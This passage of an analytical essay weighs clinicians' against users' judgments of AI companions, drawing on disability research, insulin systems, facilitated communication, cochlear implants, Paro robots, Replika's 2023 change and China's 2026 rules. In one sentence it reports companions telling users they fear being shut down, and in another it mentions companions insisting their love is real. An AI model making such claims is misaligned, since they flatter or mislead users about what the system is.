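In *Physicians' perceptions of people with disability and their health*, a survey of 714 practising US physicians, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. This may be true on average, partly because disabled people often face poverty and exclusion, but it is risky to assume it of a particular patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the belief that disabled people are badly off has contributed to decisions to deny disabled infants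 life-saving treatment.

Other comparisons find a much smaller gap. In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) combined 30 studies in which patients and other people rated states of ill health. Patients rated the states only 0.20 standard deviations higher on average. When studies asked how many years of life people would give up to be healthy, the difference was about half a year out of ten. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) had found no clear gap in an earlier analysis, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspected that much of the gap comes from how researchers measure it.

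For companions, the differences between types of rating and groups of raters matter more than the average. The gap was 0.67 standard deviations when patients rated their own health, against 0.14 when they rated a written description, so living in a health state seems to teach people something that a description leaves out. Members of the public rated health states lower than patients did, by 0.27, but professionals and relatives gave about the same ratings as patients. Peeters suggests this is because professionals and relatives have experience with patients. Emergency staff also meet patients, but usually during a crisis. By analogy, a therapist who has talked to companion users for years may understand them fairly well, while a psychiatrist who has met only those in hospital may not. The analogy is only suggestive, because Peeters excluded studies of mental illness.

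A rival explanation is that the gap arises partly because patients adapt. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles on whose ratings are more accurate and found that both sides appeal to adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport and get very good at it. That person's life has improved, and outsiders who didn't foresee it were wrong. But a patient's contentment may also rest on an adaptive preference, which makes it less clear that this contentment should be the standard.

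People may also come to use the rating scale differently. In *A pre-illness reference reminder alters cross-sectional patient-reported outcome responses*, surgical patients who were reminded of their health before they fell ill reported more severe problems than patients who got no reminder. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with motor neurone disease, offers another explanation: when asked about their quality of life, people name the good things they still have and treat their disability as a given. According to the evidence reviewed in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, shifting scales probably can't explain most of the gap. Healthy people also focus on what a disability would change, overlook what it would leave unchanged, and underestimate how much they would adapt.

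A clinician who imagines being in love with a chatbot could easily make the same mistake, by thinking about the chatbot and overlooking the user's job, sister and dog. So the disability research is a good reason to distrust outsiders' impressions of how miserable companion users are, but a weaker reason to distrust their judgments about the companion's effects. The question for someone with a spinal injury is how good life is now, because the injury can't be undone. But a companion user could stop, and even a contented one might be happier without the companion.

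A government need not use patients' ratings, even if they are more accurate. Helgesson and colleagues note that the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England and Wales uses the general public's ratings, while its Swedish counterpart prefers ratings from people who have the condition. One argument for using the public's ratings is that taxpayers pay for the treatment. This argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if taxpayers knew very little about the illness.

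### Is human contact always the healthy choice?

OpenAI's sample reply implies that a person who prefers AI to people is missing something. That is a reasonable guess for many users, but some autistic people might object that the reply defines health by how other people socialize.

Psychologists had long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a lack of empathy or social skill. In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, which he called the double empathy problem. A non-autistic colleague who mistakes an autistic person's blunt email for rudeness has also failed to understand someone, but only the autistic person is likely to be sent to social skills training.

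If he is right, autistic people should get on better with one another than the older theory predicts, and there is some evidence that they do. In a 2020 experiment, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had groups of people pass a story from one person to the next. All-autistic groups kept as many details as non-autistic groups, while mixed groups lost more. A larger replication published in 2025 found that all three kinds of group did about equally well. That is evidence against a special problem in mixed groups, and also against the idea that autistic people can't communicate well.

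*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) examines whether the ideas of human behaviour held by people who build human-like AI reinforce non-autistic norms. It notes that robot designers have often left autistic people out. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) suggests building models that help autistic and non-autistic people adapt to each other, without privileging one style of communication. Such a model might help a colleague interpret a blunt email as well as help its author soften it.

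Autistic people who use AI companions may still want human company. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, a 34-year-old autistic data analyst who works nights and uses the companion app Paradot. He calls himself "a social animal" and values the app as a place to practise. After rehearsing there, he told people he was autistic, and they reacted better than he had feared. But he complains that his companions agree with everything.

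López would probably like the approach of Lynn Koegel, a Stanford researcher who told the magazine that she uses AI to make conversation with people easier and isn't trying to make it a friend. But another autistic user might have worked on such conversation for years, found it exhausting and want a companion for its own sake. Koegel thinks the end goal should always be success in real-life situations. She may be right about most people who come to her for help, but by saying "always" she goes beyond a clinical aim and takes a view about how everyone should live.

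Clinicians do have evidence for caring about human contact. A large 2015 review by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that socially isolated people were about 29% more likely than others to die during the studies, and people who felt lonely were about 26% more likely to. So isolation may be dangerous even for someone who doesn't mind it. But the studies were observational, and some of the link may exist because illness isolates people. The studies also didn't focus on autistic people, and they can't show whether a weekly online game with friends protects someone as well as a dinner party does.

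A fairer standard would be whether a person has the contact they want, in a form they can tolerate, and somebody who would notice if they fell ill. By that standard, clinicians could still worry about a user who has lost touch with everyone, but they would have less reason to worry about one who sees two friends a month, mostly communicates in writing and tells ChatGPT that people are tiring.

### Which questions each group can answer

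The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to sort out such disputes in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They treat expertise as something people acquire by doing a thing or living among those who do it, with or without a certificate. One of their main examples comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive rain fell on sheep farms after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists at first expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted decades. The scientists had based this estimate on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the fells were largely peat. They also ran an experiment with penned sheep, though the farmers warned that animals used to open fells would lose condition in pens.

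Collins and Evans would say that the farmers were experts on hill sheep, and that the scientists should have used that expertise. But the farmers were not experts on caesium, and nobody became an expert on either subject just by being an ordinary member of the public. Heavy users are in much the same position. They know from experience how a companion behaves after an update and how a safety message affects a conversation, but that gives them no special knowledge of psychosis.

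Collins and Evans also describe a kind of expertise in which someone understands a group's talk fluently but can't do what the group does. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He and a physicist both answered written questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which man was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In similar tests, colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, but people with normal vision couldn't pass as colour-blind. Colour-blind people have listened to others talk about colour all their lives, while hardly anyone has spent much time listening to colour-blind people.

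An AI company could run this test on its advisers. A clinician and a heavy user would both answer questions about life with a companion, and other heavy users would try to pick out the clinician. Clinicians who passed might still be wrong about companions, but they would at least understand the people they were judging. The AIDS activists who learned enough virology to argue with scientists had acquired the same kind of fluency, as laypeople learning the experts' field.

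| Question | Who can best answer it | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person manic, or close to suicide? | A clinician who examines them | More than a transcript |
| How many users does a feature harm or help? | Statisticians | Company data, and a comparison group |
| Does a safety message comfort people or humiliate them? | Users who have received one | Reports from people who left |
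| How will people get round a rule? | Heavy users | A test of whether many would bother |
| Does this user have other people to rely on? | The user, and those close to them | A way to check, if the danger is serious |
| How much human company should a person want? | No profession | A decision about who may choose |

Brian Wynne, who did the research on the sheep farmers, and Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and politics, objected to Collins and Evans that somebody has to decide what the technical question is, and that this choice is already political. OpenAI's taxonomy supports their objection. Once the company has defined unhealthy attachment, statisticians can count cases and clinicians can rate replies. But the definition depends partly on the last question in the table, and the only people OpenAI's published account describes as reviewing it are outside experts.

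### What clinicians see that users don't

Experts have a good reply to much of this, which is that clinicians treat people whose cases end badly, and those people are mostly missing from users' forums. A psychiatrist who has seen many manic episodes knows that a patient who has stopped sleeping and feels wonderful may be in serious danger. Someone in a first episode usually doesn't know that, and a companion may congratulate them on their energy instead of warning them.

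However, even when clinicians are right about their own patients, their experience misleads them about how common harm is. Patricia and Jacob Cohen called this the clinician's illusion in 1984. Suppose a companion harms 1,000 of its 100,000 users. Half of the harmed users mention the companion to a clinician, as does one in 1,000 of the others. Clinicians will then see about 600 companion users, 83% of whom were harmed, although the companion harmed only 1% of all its users.

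The experts can also reply that they can disagree about hard cases and still know the answers to easy ones. Bentley and colleagues provide some support for this. Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental health company, judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. They answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, and all three clinicians assigned to a conversation gave the same rating about three-quarters of the time.

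Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed more about the gravest cases, replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, than about replies involving attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference between suicide and the attention disorder was modest, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The paper also cites research in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

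These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jafari's psychiatrists were mostly judging how good a reply was, whereas the Spring Health clinicians were checking it for particular failures. Psychiatrists can disagree about how directive to be with a suicidal person and still all reject a reply that supplies a suicide method. They don't need to predict which user will die to know that a chatbot should never supply one. The Spring Health clinicians had trained together on one set of rules, which probably raised their agreement, but a company could train its reviewers the same way.

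So the experts' reply is convincing where the bad outcome is unmistakable and the chatbot's failure is specific, but much less so for emotional reliance, where clinicians have a less clear picture of the harm. For example, the Spring Health rules treat encouraging reliance on AI over human help as having high potential for harm. That makes sense for someone planning suicide, who may need help in person. It doesn't mean a chatbot should respond the same way to an adult who is well and says a companion is easier company than their colleagues.

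OpenAI could measure how far clinicians and users differ by asking heavy users, and people who have quit, to rate the same replies about emotional reliance that its clinicians rated. If clinicians and users both rejected a reply, there would be little reason to keep it. If clinicians liked a reply but users hated it, the company could follow up, with consent, with people who had received a similar one. It could ask them a few months later whether they had seen more of their friends or had taken the conversation to another chatbot.

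## What earlier disputes over assistive technology show

Arguments about AI companions are only a few years old, so few of the claims on either side have been tested over time. Disputes over older assistive technologies have gone on much longer. Patients in one dispute were right well before regulators approved what they were doing, while devoted families in another were wrong for years about who was writing their children's words.

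### Insulin systems that patients built themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to work out how much to take several times a day. Taking too little damages the body over years, and an overdose can kill someone in their sleep. By the early 2010s, many patients wore a sensor that measured their glucose and a pump that delivered insulin, but no company sold software that used the sensor's readings to set the dose. Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, wrote an algorithm to do this with her partner, and in 2015 they published the code for anyone to use, as The Hospitalist (2022) reported. Thousands of people built their own systems under the slogan "We are not waiting".

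These users said they had steadier glucose and slept better. Many clinicians hesitated to support software that no regulator had assessed. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised devices after one person using such a system had an insulin overdose. But the agency controls what companies sell, and it didn't stop people from building their own systems. Adults decided for themselves whether to accept the risk, and parents decided for their children, much as advocates of the dignity of risk would have wanted.

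The early evidence was thin. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* counted six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study, all small and self-reported. In the larger *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, by Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), 558 people who started using a home-built system called Loop increased the share of time they spent in the target glucose range from 67% to 73%. A sceptic could reply that people motivated enough to assemble their own medical device would probably do well with any treatment.

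A randomised trial called CREATE answered much of this objection. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported on 97 patients in New Zealand, aged 7 to 70. Of these, 44 used an open-source system and 53 used a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, time in the target blood sugar range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. According to *Open-Source Looping Officially Works* (2022), the patients with the worst control at the start improved most, so the benefit wasn't confined to people who were already managing well. Lewis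 said the results were "not new to those of us using these systems".

She was right about the benefit, but users could not have answered every question the trial left open either. With 44 people on the system for six months, CREATE would almost certainly have missed a software fault that killed one user in 10,000. It also compared the open-source system with a pump that needed manual dosing, not with the automated systems that companies had begun to sell. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a later trial in which 20 people got results similar to those of commercial systems.

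Regulators moved slowly, then accepted part of what patients had made. In mid-January 2023, ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* still described the lack of FDA approval as an obstacle, because clinicians had to be willing to learn from their own patients. Later that month, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that a non-profit had prepared for review. According to the case report *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, none of the main commercial products are on sale in China, so patients there who want automatic dosing still have to rely on home-built systems.

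The insulin case is a strong precedent for user control over AI companions, but it fits them only in part. Like Lewis, heavy companion users speak about their own lives. However, Lewis had a sensor that gave her, her doctor and the FDA the same number every few minutes, and nothing comparable measures whether a companion is doing someone good. The insulin users could also read the code, and no company could change it overnight. Releasing GPT-4o's weights, as the #keep4o movement demanded, would have put its members in a similar position.

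### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who can't speak while that person points to letters or types. The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed the method, and Douglas Biklen, an American professor of education, brought it to the United States around 1990. People whom doctors had judged to have severe intellectual disabilities seemed to produce fluent sentences. Parents who had never heard their child speak read messages saying that the child loved them.

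Some of the messages had serious consequences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl with cerebral palsy who asked through a facilitator to leave her institution and go to school. A court allowed it. Other messages accused people of sexual abuse. Courts and families therefore needed to know who was writing them.

Researchers found a simple way to check who supplies the words. They show a person and their facilitator different pictures, and neither can see the other's. If the person sees a cup and the facilitator sees a shoe, a typed "cup" must have come from the person and a typed "shoe" from the facilitator.

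Wheeler and colleagues ran this test in 1993 at an institutional autism programme, with 9 facilitators and the 12 residents who were best at facilitated typing. According to the summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, when the facilitator and resident saw different pictures, the only correct answers named the picture the facilitator saw. The residents also failed when they typed without help, and when the facilitator didn't know what the picture showed. In another 1993 study, Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training, with the facilitators screened from the questions. None showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate.

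Test anxiety, which supporters have raised as an objection, could explain a blank page or a wrong answer, but it can't explain how someone typed the correct name of a picture they had never seen. The facilitators seem to have guided the typing with small movements they didn't notice making, as people do with a Ouija board, so their confidence, though sincere, had no value as evidence.

Almost none of the professional bodies support facilitated communication. *Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), calls it "a discredited technique that should not be used". ASHA lists among its harms false allegations of abuse and time taken away from methods that might let a person communicate independently. In May 2026, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted its own statement of opposition, *Facilitated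 Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which lists eight other national organisations that don't support the method or a related one, and one that does.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposed ASHA's statement. It complained that ASHA had accepted comments from non-speaking autistic people but had not worked with them or their organisations, and it wanted professionals to assess each person individually. The complaint about procedure is fair, since some non-speaking people type without anyone touching them and could have helped. ASHA's statement exempts independent typing, but any suspicion it creates also affects people who type independently. Consultation could not have replaced the picture test on the factual question, though, because accepting comments typed through a facilitator as the non-speaking person's view assumes that the person wrote them, which is the point in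 dispute.

Defenders have looked for other evidence. A 2023 study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, reports that the disabled person's own style shows in facilitated writing. But a facilitator may write differently for each person they support, so a difference in style is weaker evidence of authorship than a correct answer the facilitator could not have known.

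The evidence also hasn't ended the practice. The National Autism Center (2026) warns that discredited methods have returned under new names. The same year, a US federal autism panel called on the government to pay for training in assisted spelling, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism*. Elizabeth Bonker, a panel member who communicates using a keyboard that her mother holds, proposed the resolution.

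Most of the mistaken testimony in this history came from facilitators and relatives who believed they were passing on someone else's words, and the disabled people may never have claimed anything. It would therefore be a mistake to cite this history against companion users who describe their own lives. The warning applies to anyone who speaks for a user, such as a parent describing what a chatbot means to a teenager, or a company describing what its customers want. It also applies to users who say their companion is afraid of being shut down, because a language model tends to follow the user's lead.

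Authorship could become a problem in consultations too. Some autistic users already ask ChatGPT to rephrase their messages. If a user asks a companion to draft a statement on why companions should stay available, a regulator can't easily tell which arguments came from the user. The regulator shouldn't discard the statement, since the user may need help with writing, but could go through it with the user, with the companion switched off and, if necessary, a human supporter present.

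### Cochlear implants for deaf children

A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. The FDA approved implants for children over two in 1990. The next year the National Association of the Deaf (NAD), the main organisation of deaf Americans, called the decision "unsound scientifically, procedurally, and ethically" (Christiansen and Leigh, *Children With Cochlear Implants*, 2004).

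Lantos (2012), in *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, explains that the NAD considered implants for children still experimental and thought the FDA should have formally consulted deaf organisations and scholars. The NAD also regarded deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority. It held that nobody should alter a child biologically to make them part of the majority, even if this would make the child's life easier. In the early twentieth century, many schools for deaf children had banned signing and taught lip-reading instead, although only about a third of English sounds are visible on the lips. Many deaf people saw implants as a surgical version of the same policy.

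The NAD had a good case on the science. In CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), the transcript of a conference call, the hearing researcher Karen Kirk described the first results in children as "really very modest". These children could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels, but they understood very little by listening alone. The NAD's complaint about procedure was also fair. The panel at the National Institutes of Health's 1995 conference on implants had no representative of Deaf culture and did not directly address how children learn to sign.

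Then the devices improved and surgeons began to operate on younger children. According to Lantos, later studies found that results varied widely. Some children with implants managed well in the hearing world, but more still needed special help or used sign language alongside speech.

In October 2000 the NAD replaced its statement with one that respected parents' right to choose an implant and described implants as a tool, not a cure. I. King Jordan, a former president of Gallaudet, the university for deaf students in Washington, attributed the change to bad publicity and criticism from moderates. Lantos adds that follow-up studies had by then answered some of the early questions. The NAD still argued that doctors may know the inner ear but are not "experts regarding the inner lives of deaf children", and it asked for research independent of the manufacturers. Doctors who had assumed that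 a deaf child would have an unhappy life may well have made the mistake behind the disability paradox.

Christiansen and Leigh analysed 439 replies to a 1999 survey of parents whose children had implants. Two-thirds were very satisfied with their child's progress, and 62% wished the operation had taken place earlier. Only 24% of the parents who received the questionnaire returned it, and Christiansen and Leigh acknowledge that parents with bad experiences were hard to recruit. Of those who replied, 59% said their child was behind hearing classmates in reading, so many of the satisfied parents had children who were struggling.

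Parents and deaf adults could disagree about whether a child's implant had worked. About half the parents had chosen it mainly to help their child speak, while a deaf adult might care more about whether the child was fluent in any language by age five. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* argues that the main cause of poor outcomes among deaf people is a lack of early access to a full language, rather than hearing loss itself, and that signing later can't entirely repair the damage. Yet according to *The moral case for sign language education*, practitioners have discouraged parents from signing to children with implants. Better studies could answer the factual question of whether early signing helps or hinders speech, but they couldn't settle how much speech matters for a child who could live a full life in sign language.

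Someone also has to decide for children who are too young to choose an implant themselves. The Canadian Association of the Deaf concentrates on these children and doesn't object when deaf adults choose implants for themselves. *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* reports that some Deaf Americans advised parents to wait until a child was a teenager and could decide. But the brain learns to interpret sound most easily in the early years, so parents who wait are also making a choice for the child. *Hearing Parents' Voices* presents the argument that an early implant leaves more options open, since the child can learn both spoken and signed language. That is persuasive if parents do teach both, though an implant may also destroy the child's remaining hearing. In practice parents decided, and roughly half of those in the 1999 survey had never met a deaf adult before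 deciding.

The organisations of people with hearing loss disagreed. IFHOH, the International Federation of Hard of Hearing People, has supported implants for all age groups since the mid-1990s. Its members mostly want to hear better, whereas the NAD's members include many people whose first language is a sign language. A government that consulted only one of these groups could truthfully have said it had listened to the people affected.

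Doctors offered cochlear implants and an organisation of disabled people resisted them. The sides are reversed with AI companions, where heavy users want features that many clinicians distrust. Giving users more say may therefore lead to less technology as well as more. The comparison works best for teenagers, whose parents and legislators decide for them. But teenagers lose much less by waiting than deaf children do. A deaf child who gets an implant at 18 may never learn to understand speech with it, while there is no sign that 18 is too late to start using an AI companion. A lonely 15-year-old might still lose something important in the meantime.

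### Robot seals and the argument from deception

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby seal. It has sensors for touch and sound, moves its head and flippers, coos, and can learn to respond to a name. Care homes use it mainly with residents who have dementia, and its supporters say it calms them and improves their mood.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, raised the best-known objection to such robots. A philosopher and an aged-care consultant, they argued roughly as follows:

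- Premise 1: A robot can't love or care for anyone.
- Premise 2: People who feel loved by a robot therefore benefit, in most cases, only because they are deluded about what it is.
- Premise 3: Most people want to be loved, and not merely to believe that they are.
- Premise 4: Deceiving people for the sake of their own happiness treats them as objects to manipulate.
- Conclusion: It is unethical to use robots to provide older people with companionship.

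They supported the third premise with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfectly convincing illusions of a better life, even though they would feel happier inside it.

They also expected care homes to use robots to save money, whatever the designers intended. Wages made up 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. The person who cleans a frail resident's room may be their main company that day, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could leave the resident lonelier.

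Some replies defend the deception. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) points out that human carers already tell white lies to avoid distressing people with dementia. If a widow asks for her husband every evening, a carer might say he will be late, because the truth would make her grieve again. The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* reports the view that it shouldn't matter if a resident believes a robot is alive, as long as the belief brings comfort. In *We Need To Talk About Deception*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) are more worried, but they focus on the harms of deception, such as misplaced trust, and suggest legislation to prevent them.

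A better reply for companion users is to deny the second premise. A reader can cry over a novel without believing that the characters exist. Sparrow and Sparrow considered such enjoyment but thought it would be slight and brief, like the pleasure of an interesting view from a window. In 2006, they could say that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Since then, people have kept AI companions for years while knowing what they are. "We're lonely, not stupid," Sara Megan Kay told Axios for *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. Kay, who started using Replika in 2021 and calls her companion her husband, said that most people like her understand the arrangement.

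The third premise still has some force against companions. If Kay wants conversation and affectionate words, she gets them. But if Sparrow and Sparrow are right about what machines can feel, a user who wants to be loved doesn't get that from today's models, even if they know the facts. Only the user can say which they want, though a companion that insists its love is real makes it harder for them to answer honestly.

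The trial results for Paro are fairly encouraging but modest. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review, found seven studies with significant effects on well-being, including three on mood. Two other studies found that residents needed less medication for symptoms such as anxiety. But counting favourable studies doesn't show how large the effects are, or how much a cheaper source of comfort would have helped.

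*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared weekly sessions with the PARO robot to sessions three times a week for 85 people in six homes. More frequent sessions reduced the burden that caregivers reported by 3.29 points. The residents' own symptoms improved by 1.98 points more, but this could have been chance (95% confidence interval from 4.10 points better to 0.15 worse). The clearest benefit was to staff, which is worthwhile, but families who are told the robot is for a resident expect it to help the resident.

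*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. These are presumably the residents most likely to know that Paro is a machine, so the finding poses a difficulty for the argument from deception.

Staff and families usually decide whether a resident gets a robot. Sparrow and Sparrow wanted older people themselves to decide, through a deliberative poll. A representative group of them would question roboticists and their critics at length and then vote. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers, rather than only a choice between a robot and nothing. Sparrow and Sparrow were among the harshest critics of artificial companions and expected the group to reject most care robots. But they proposed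 to make the group's verdict the ethical test, and they didn't think that being right about the harm entitled them to decide.

A poll like this would work better for AI companions than for Paro, because most companion users can take part, while people with advanced dementia can't. A 70-year-old who votes on robots for dementia care is partly voting for a future self whose wishes may be different.

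### What separates the cases

| Case | Who reported the benefit | Independent measure | What remained in dispute | Who stood to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-built insulin systems | Users, and parents of young users | Glucose readings | Rare faults, and who is responsible for them | At first, almost nobody |
| Facilitated communication | Facilitators and relatives | The picture test | Very little about the facts | Trainers, but not most parents |
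| Cochlear implants for children | Parents and surgeons | Language tests | Which language matters, and who chooses | Manufacturers and clinics |
| Paro | Staff, families and researchers | Partly, through symptom ratings and comparison groups | Whether comfort from a machine is good enough | The maker, and homes that cut staff |
| AI companions | Mostly users | Only partly so far | Long-term effects, and how much human company a person needs | The companies |

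Independent tests did the most to resolve these disputes, and they helped users as often as they embarrassed anyone. A doctor could dismiss Lewis as an enthusiast before CREATE, and a doctor who doubted a facilitator could seem merely prejudiced against disabled people before the picture test. Both tests worked because each isolated one claim that could turn out false. Some of what users say about AI companions is narrow enough to test this way, though "this improves my life" is too broad.

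A trial could test the claim that no other model can replace GPT-4o. Volunteers would talk to GPT-4o and a newer model for several weeks each, with the same memories and instructions, without knowing which was which. If they could tell the models apart and did better with GPT-4o, OpenAI could no longer attribute their preference to nostalgia. If they couldn't, the movement would have to drop its claim about the model, though its complaint about how OpenAI had treated people would stand. For users who mainly value having somewhere to put their thoughts, a second trial could compare a companion with a private diary.

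Whether users speak for themselves matters almost as much. People who describe their own lives have felt the effects, even if they can be wrong about the causes, whereas a proxy can be wrong about whether there was any effect. Love for the person may make that error harder to notice. Adult heavy users mostly speak for themselves. Parents, companies and clinicians who describe what users feel don't, and neither do heavy users when they describe what a companion would do for strangers.

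Better data weakened the NAD's claim that implants were experimental, but it could not settle whether a child should belong to the hearing majority. Both sides could eventually accept families using implants and sign language together. Rules for AI companions might allow a similar compromise, in which a user keeps an affectionate companion and also gets real help meeting people. This won't satisfy a critic who thinks that loving a machine is degrading in itself, but that is a moral objection, which clinical evidence can't support.

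A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but having none doesn't make someone reliable. The people who built insulin systems made almost nothing from them and were right, while parents who facilitated their own children's typing also made nothing and were wrong. With AI companions, the larger problem is that the companies also control what outsiders need to check their claims. Patients owned their glucose readings, and researchers needed only a few pictures and a screen to test facilitated communication, but nobody can run a blind comparison of GPT-4o and its successors unless OpenAI agrees to supply the old model.

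## What happened when governments restricted companions

Italy was one of the first countries to restrict an AI companion. On 2 February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy who used its app Replika. The Garante objected that Luka did not check users' ages, that Replika gave children sexual replies, and that the app could endanger emotionally fragile people. It gave Luka 20 days to explain what the company would do in response.

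That same month, Replika users outside Italy found that companions that had engaged in erotic role-play a week earlier now changed the subject. Many users had paid for this feature. Moderators of a large Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

The Garante had not required Luka to remove erotic role-play. Its order concerned personal data and applied only to people in Italy. Luka could comply by closing Replika there and address the complaint about children by checking ages. It may have worried that other regulators would follow, but that would make the removal a precaution rather than a legal duty. In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February, after conceding that the sudden change had hurt them. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, citing its lack of a legal basis for using people's data and its weak age checks.

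De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on loneliness, compared users' Reddit posts from before and after the change, and added surveys and experiments. The more a user felt that the companion had become someone else, the more they mourned it and the less they valued the changed version. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, call this kind of loss identity discontinuity, because some users thought the companion was gone even though the app and account were still there.

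The timing is good evidence that the update caused the distress, since nothing else is likely to have upset so many Replika users in the same week. The distress is weaker evidence that the relationships had been good for them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder at parting from a warm chatbot while their emotional health stayed the same, which suggests that grief is better evidence of attachment than of benefit.

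### China's Interim Measures

China went much further three years later. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. Companies had until 15 July to comply. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they don't do this, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains.

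Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users excessively, or inducing emotional dependence or addiction that damages users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, or generate content that encourages suicide. The article includes a long list of political and moral prohibitions, from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, so the Measures partly extend ordinary Chinese censorship.

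Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar relationships for all minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Adults may still have virtual partners and relatives if the provider follows the other rules.

Several articles give users something they can ask for, though often in loose terms.

| Subject | What a provider must do | What the Measures leave open |
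|---|---|---|
| Chat histories (Article 16) | Let users copy and delete them | Whether another service can read the copy |
| Closing a service (Article 20) | Give notice in advance, or promptly if that is impossible | How long the notice must be |
| Complaints and appeals (Article 21) | Offer an easy way to complain, with a procedure and deadlines | How long the deadlines are |
| Long sessions (Article 18) | Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Whether the user carries on |
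| Signs of excessive dependence (Article 18) | Show a pop-up stating that the content comes from AI | Where ordinary attachment ends |
| Danger to life (Article 13) | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | What form the intervention takes |

For adults, much of this is soft paternalism, because they can keep talking after seeing the pop-up and the clock. The ban on inducing dependence restricts the seller, and a follower of Mill could accept it, but would want to know how an inspector can distinguish induced dependence from love.

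The stated aims of China's rules are to promote healthy development of the industry, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). China also has a long record of limiting children's time on video games and the internet. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit against Character.AI, although China itself had not had such widely publicised cases (Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). So the regulators acted partly on evidence about children in another country, which is reasonable if the products are similar.

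Chinese evidence for the restrictions was thinner. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, a Beijing Review article (杨, 2026), cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% agreed that they "only want to chat with AI" and not with real people. That is worrying if it reflects a lasting preference, but a 13-year-old might give the same answer after a bad day at school. The article also cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions eased loneliness but long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression.

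### Who had a say in the Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published the draft on 27 December 2025, and users could comment by email or letter until 25 January 2026. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since the agencies were free to ignore all the comments.

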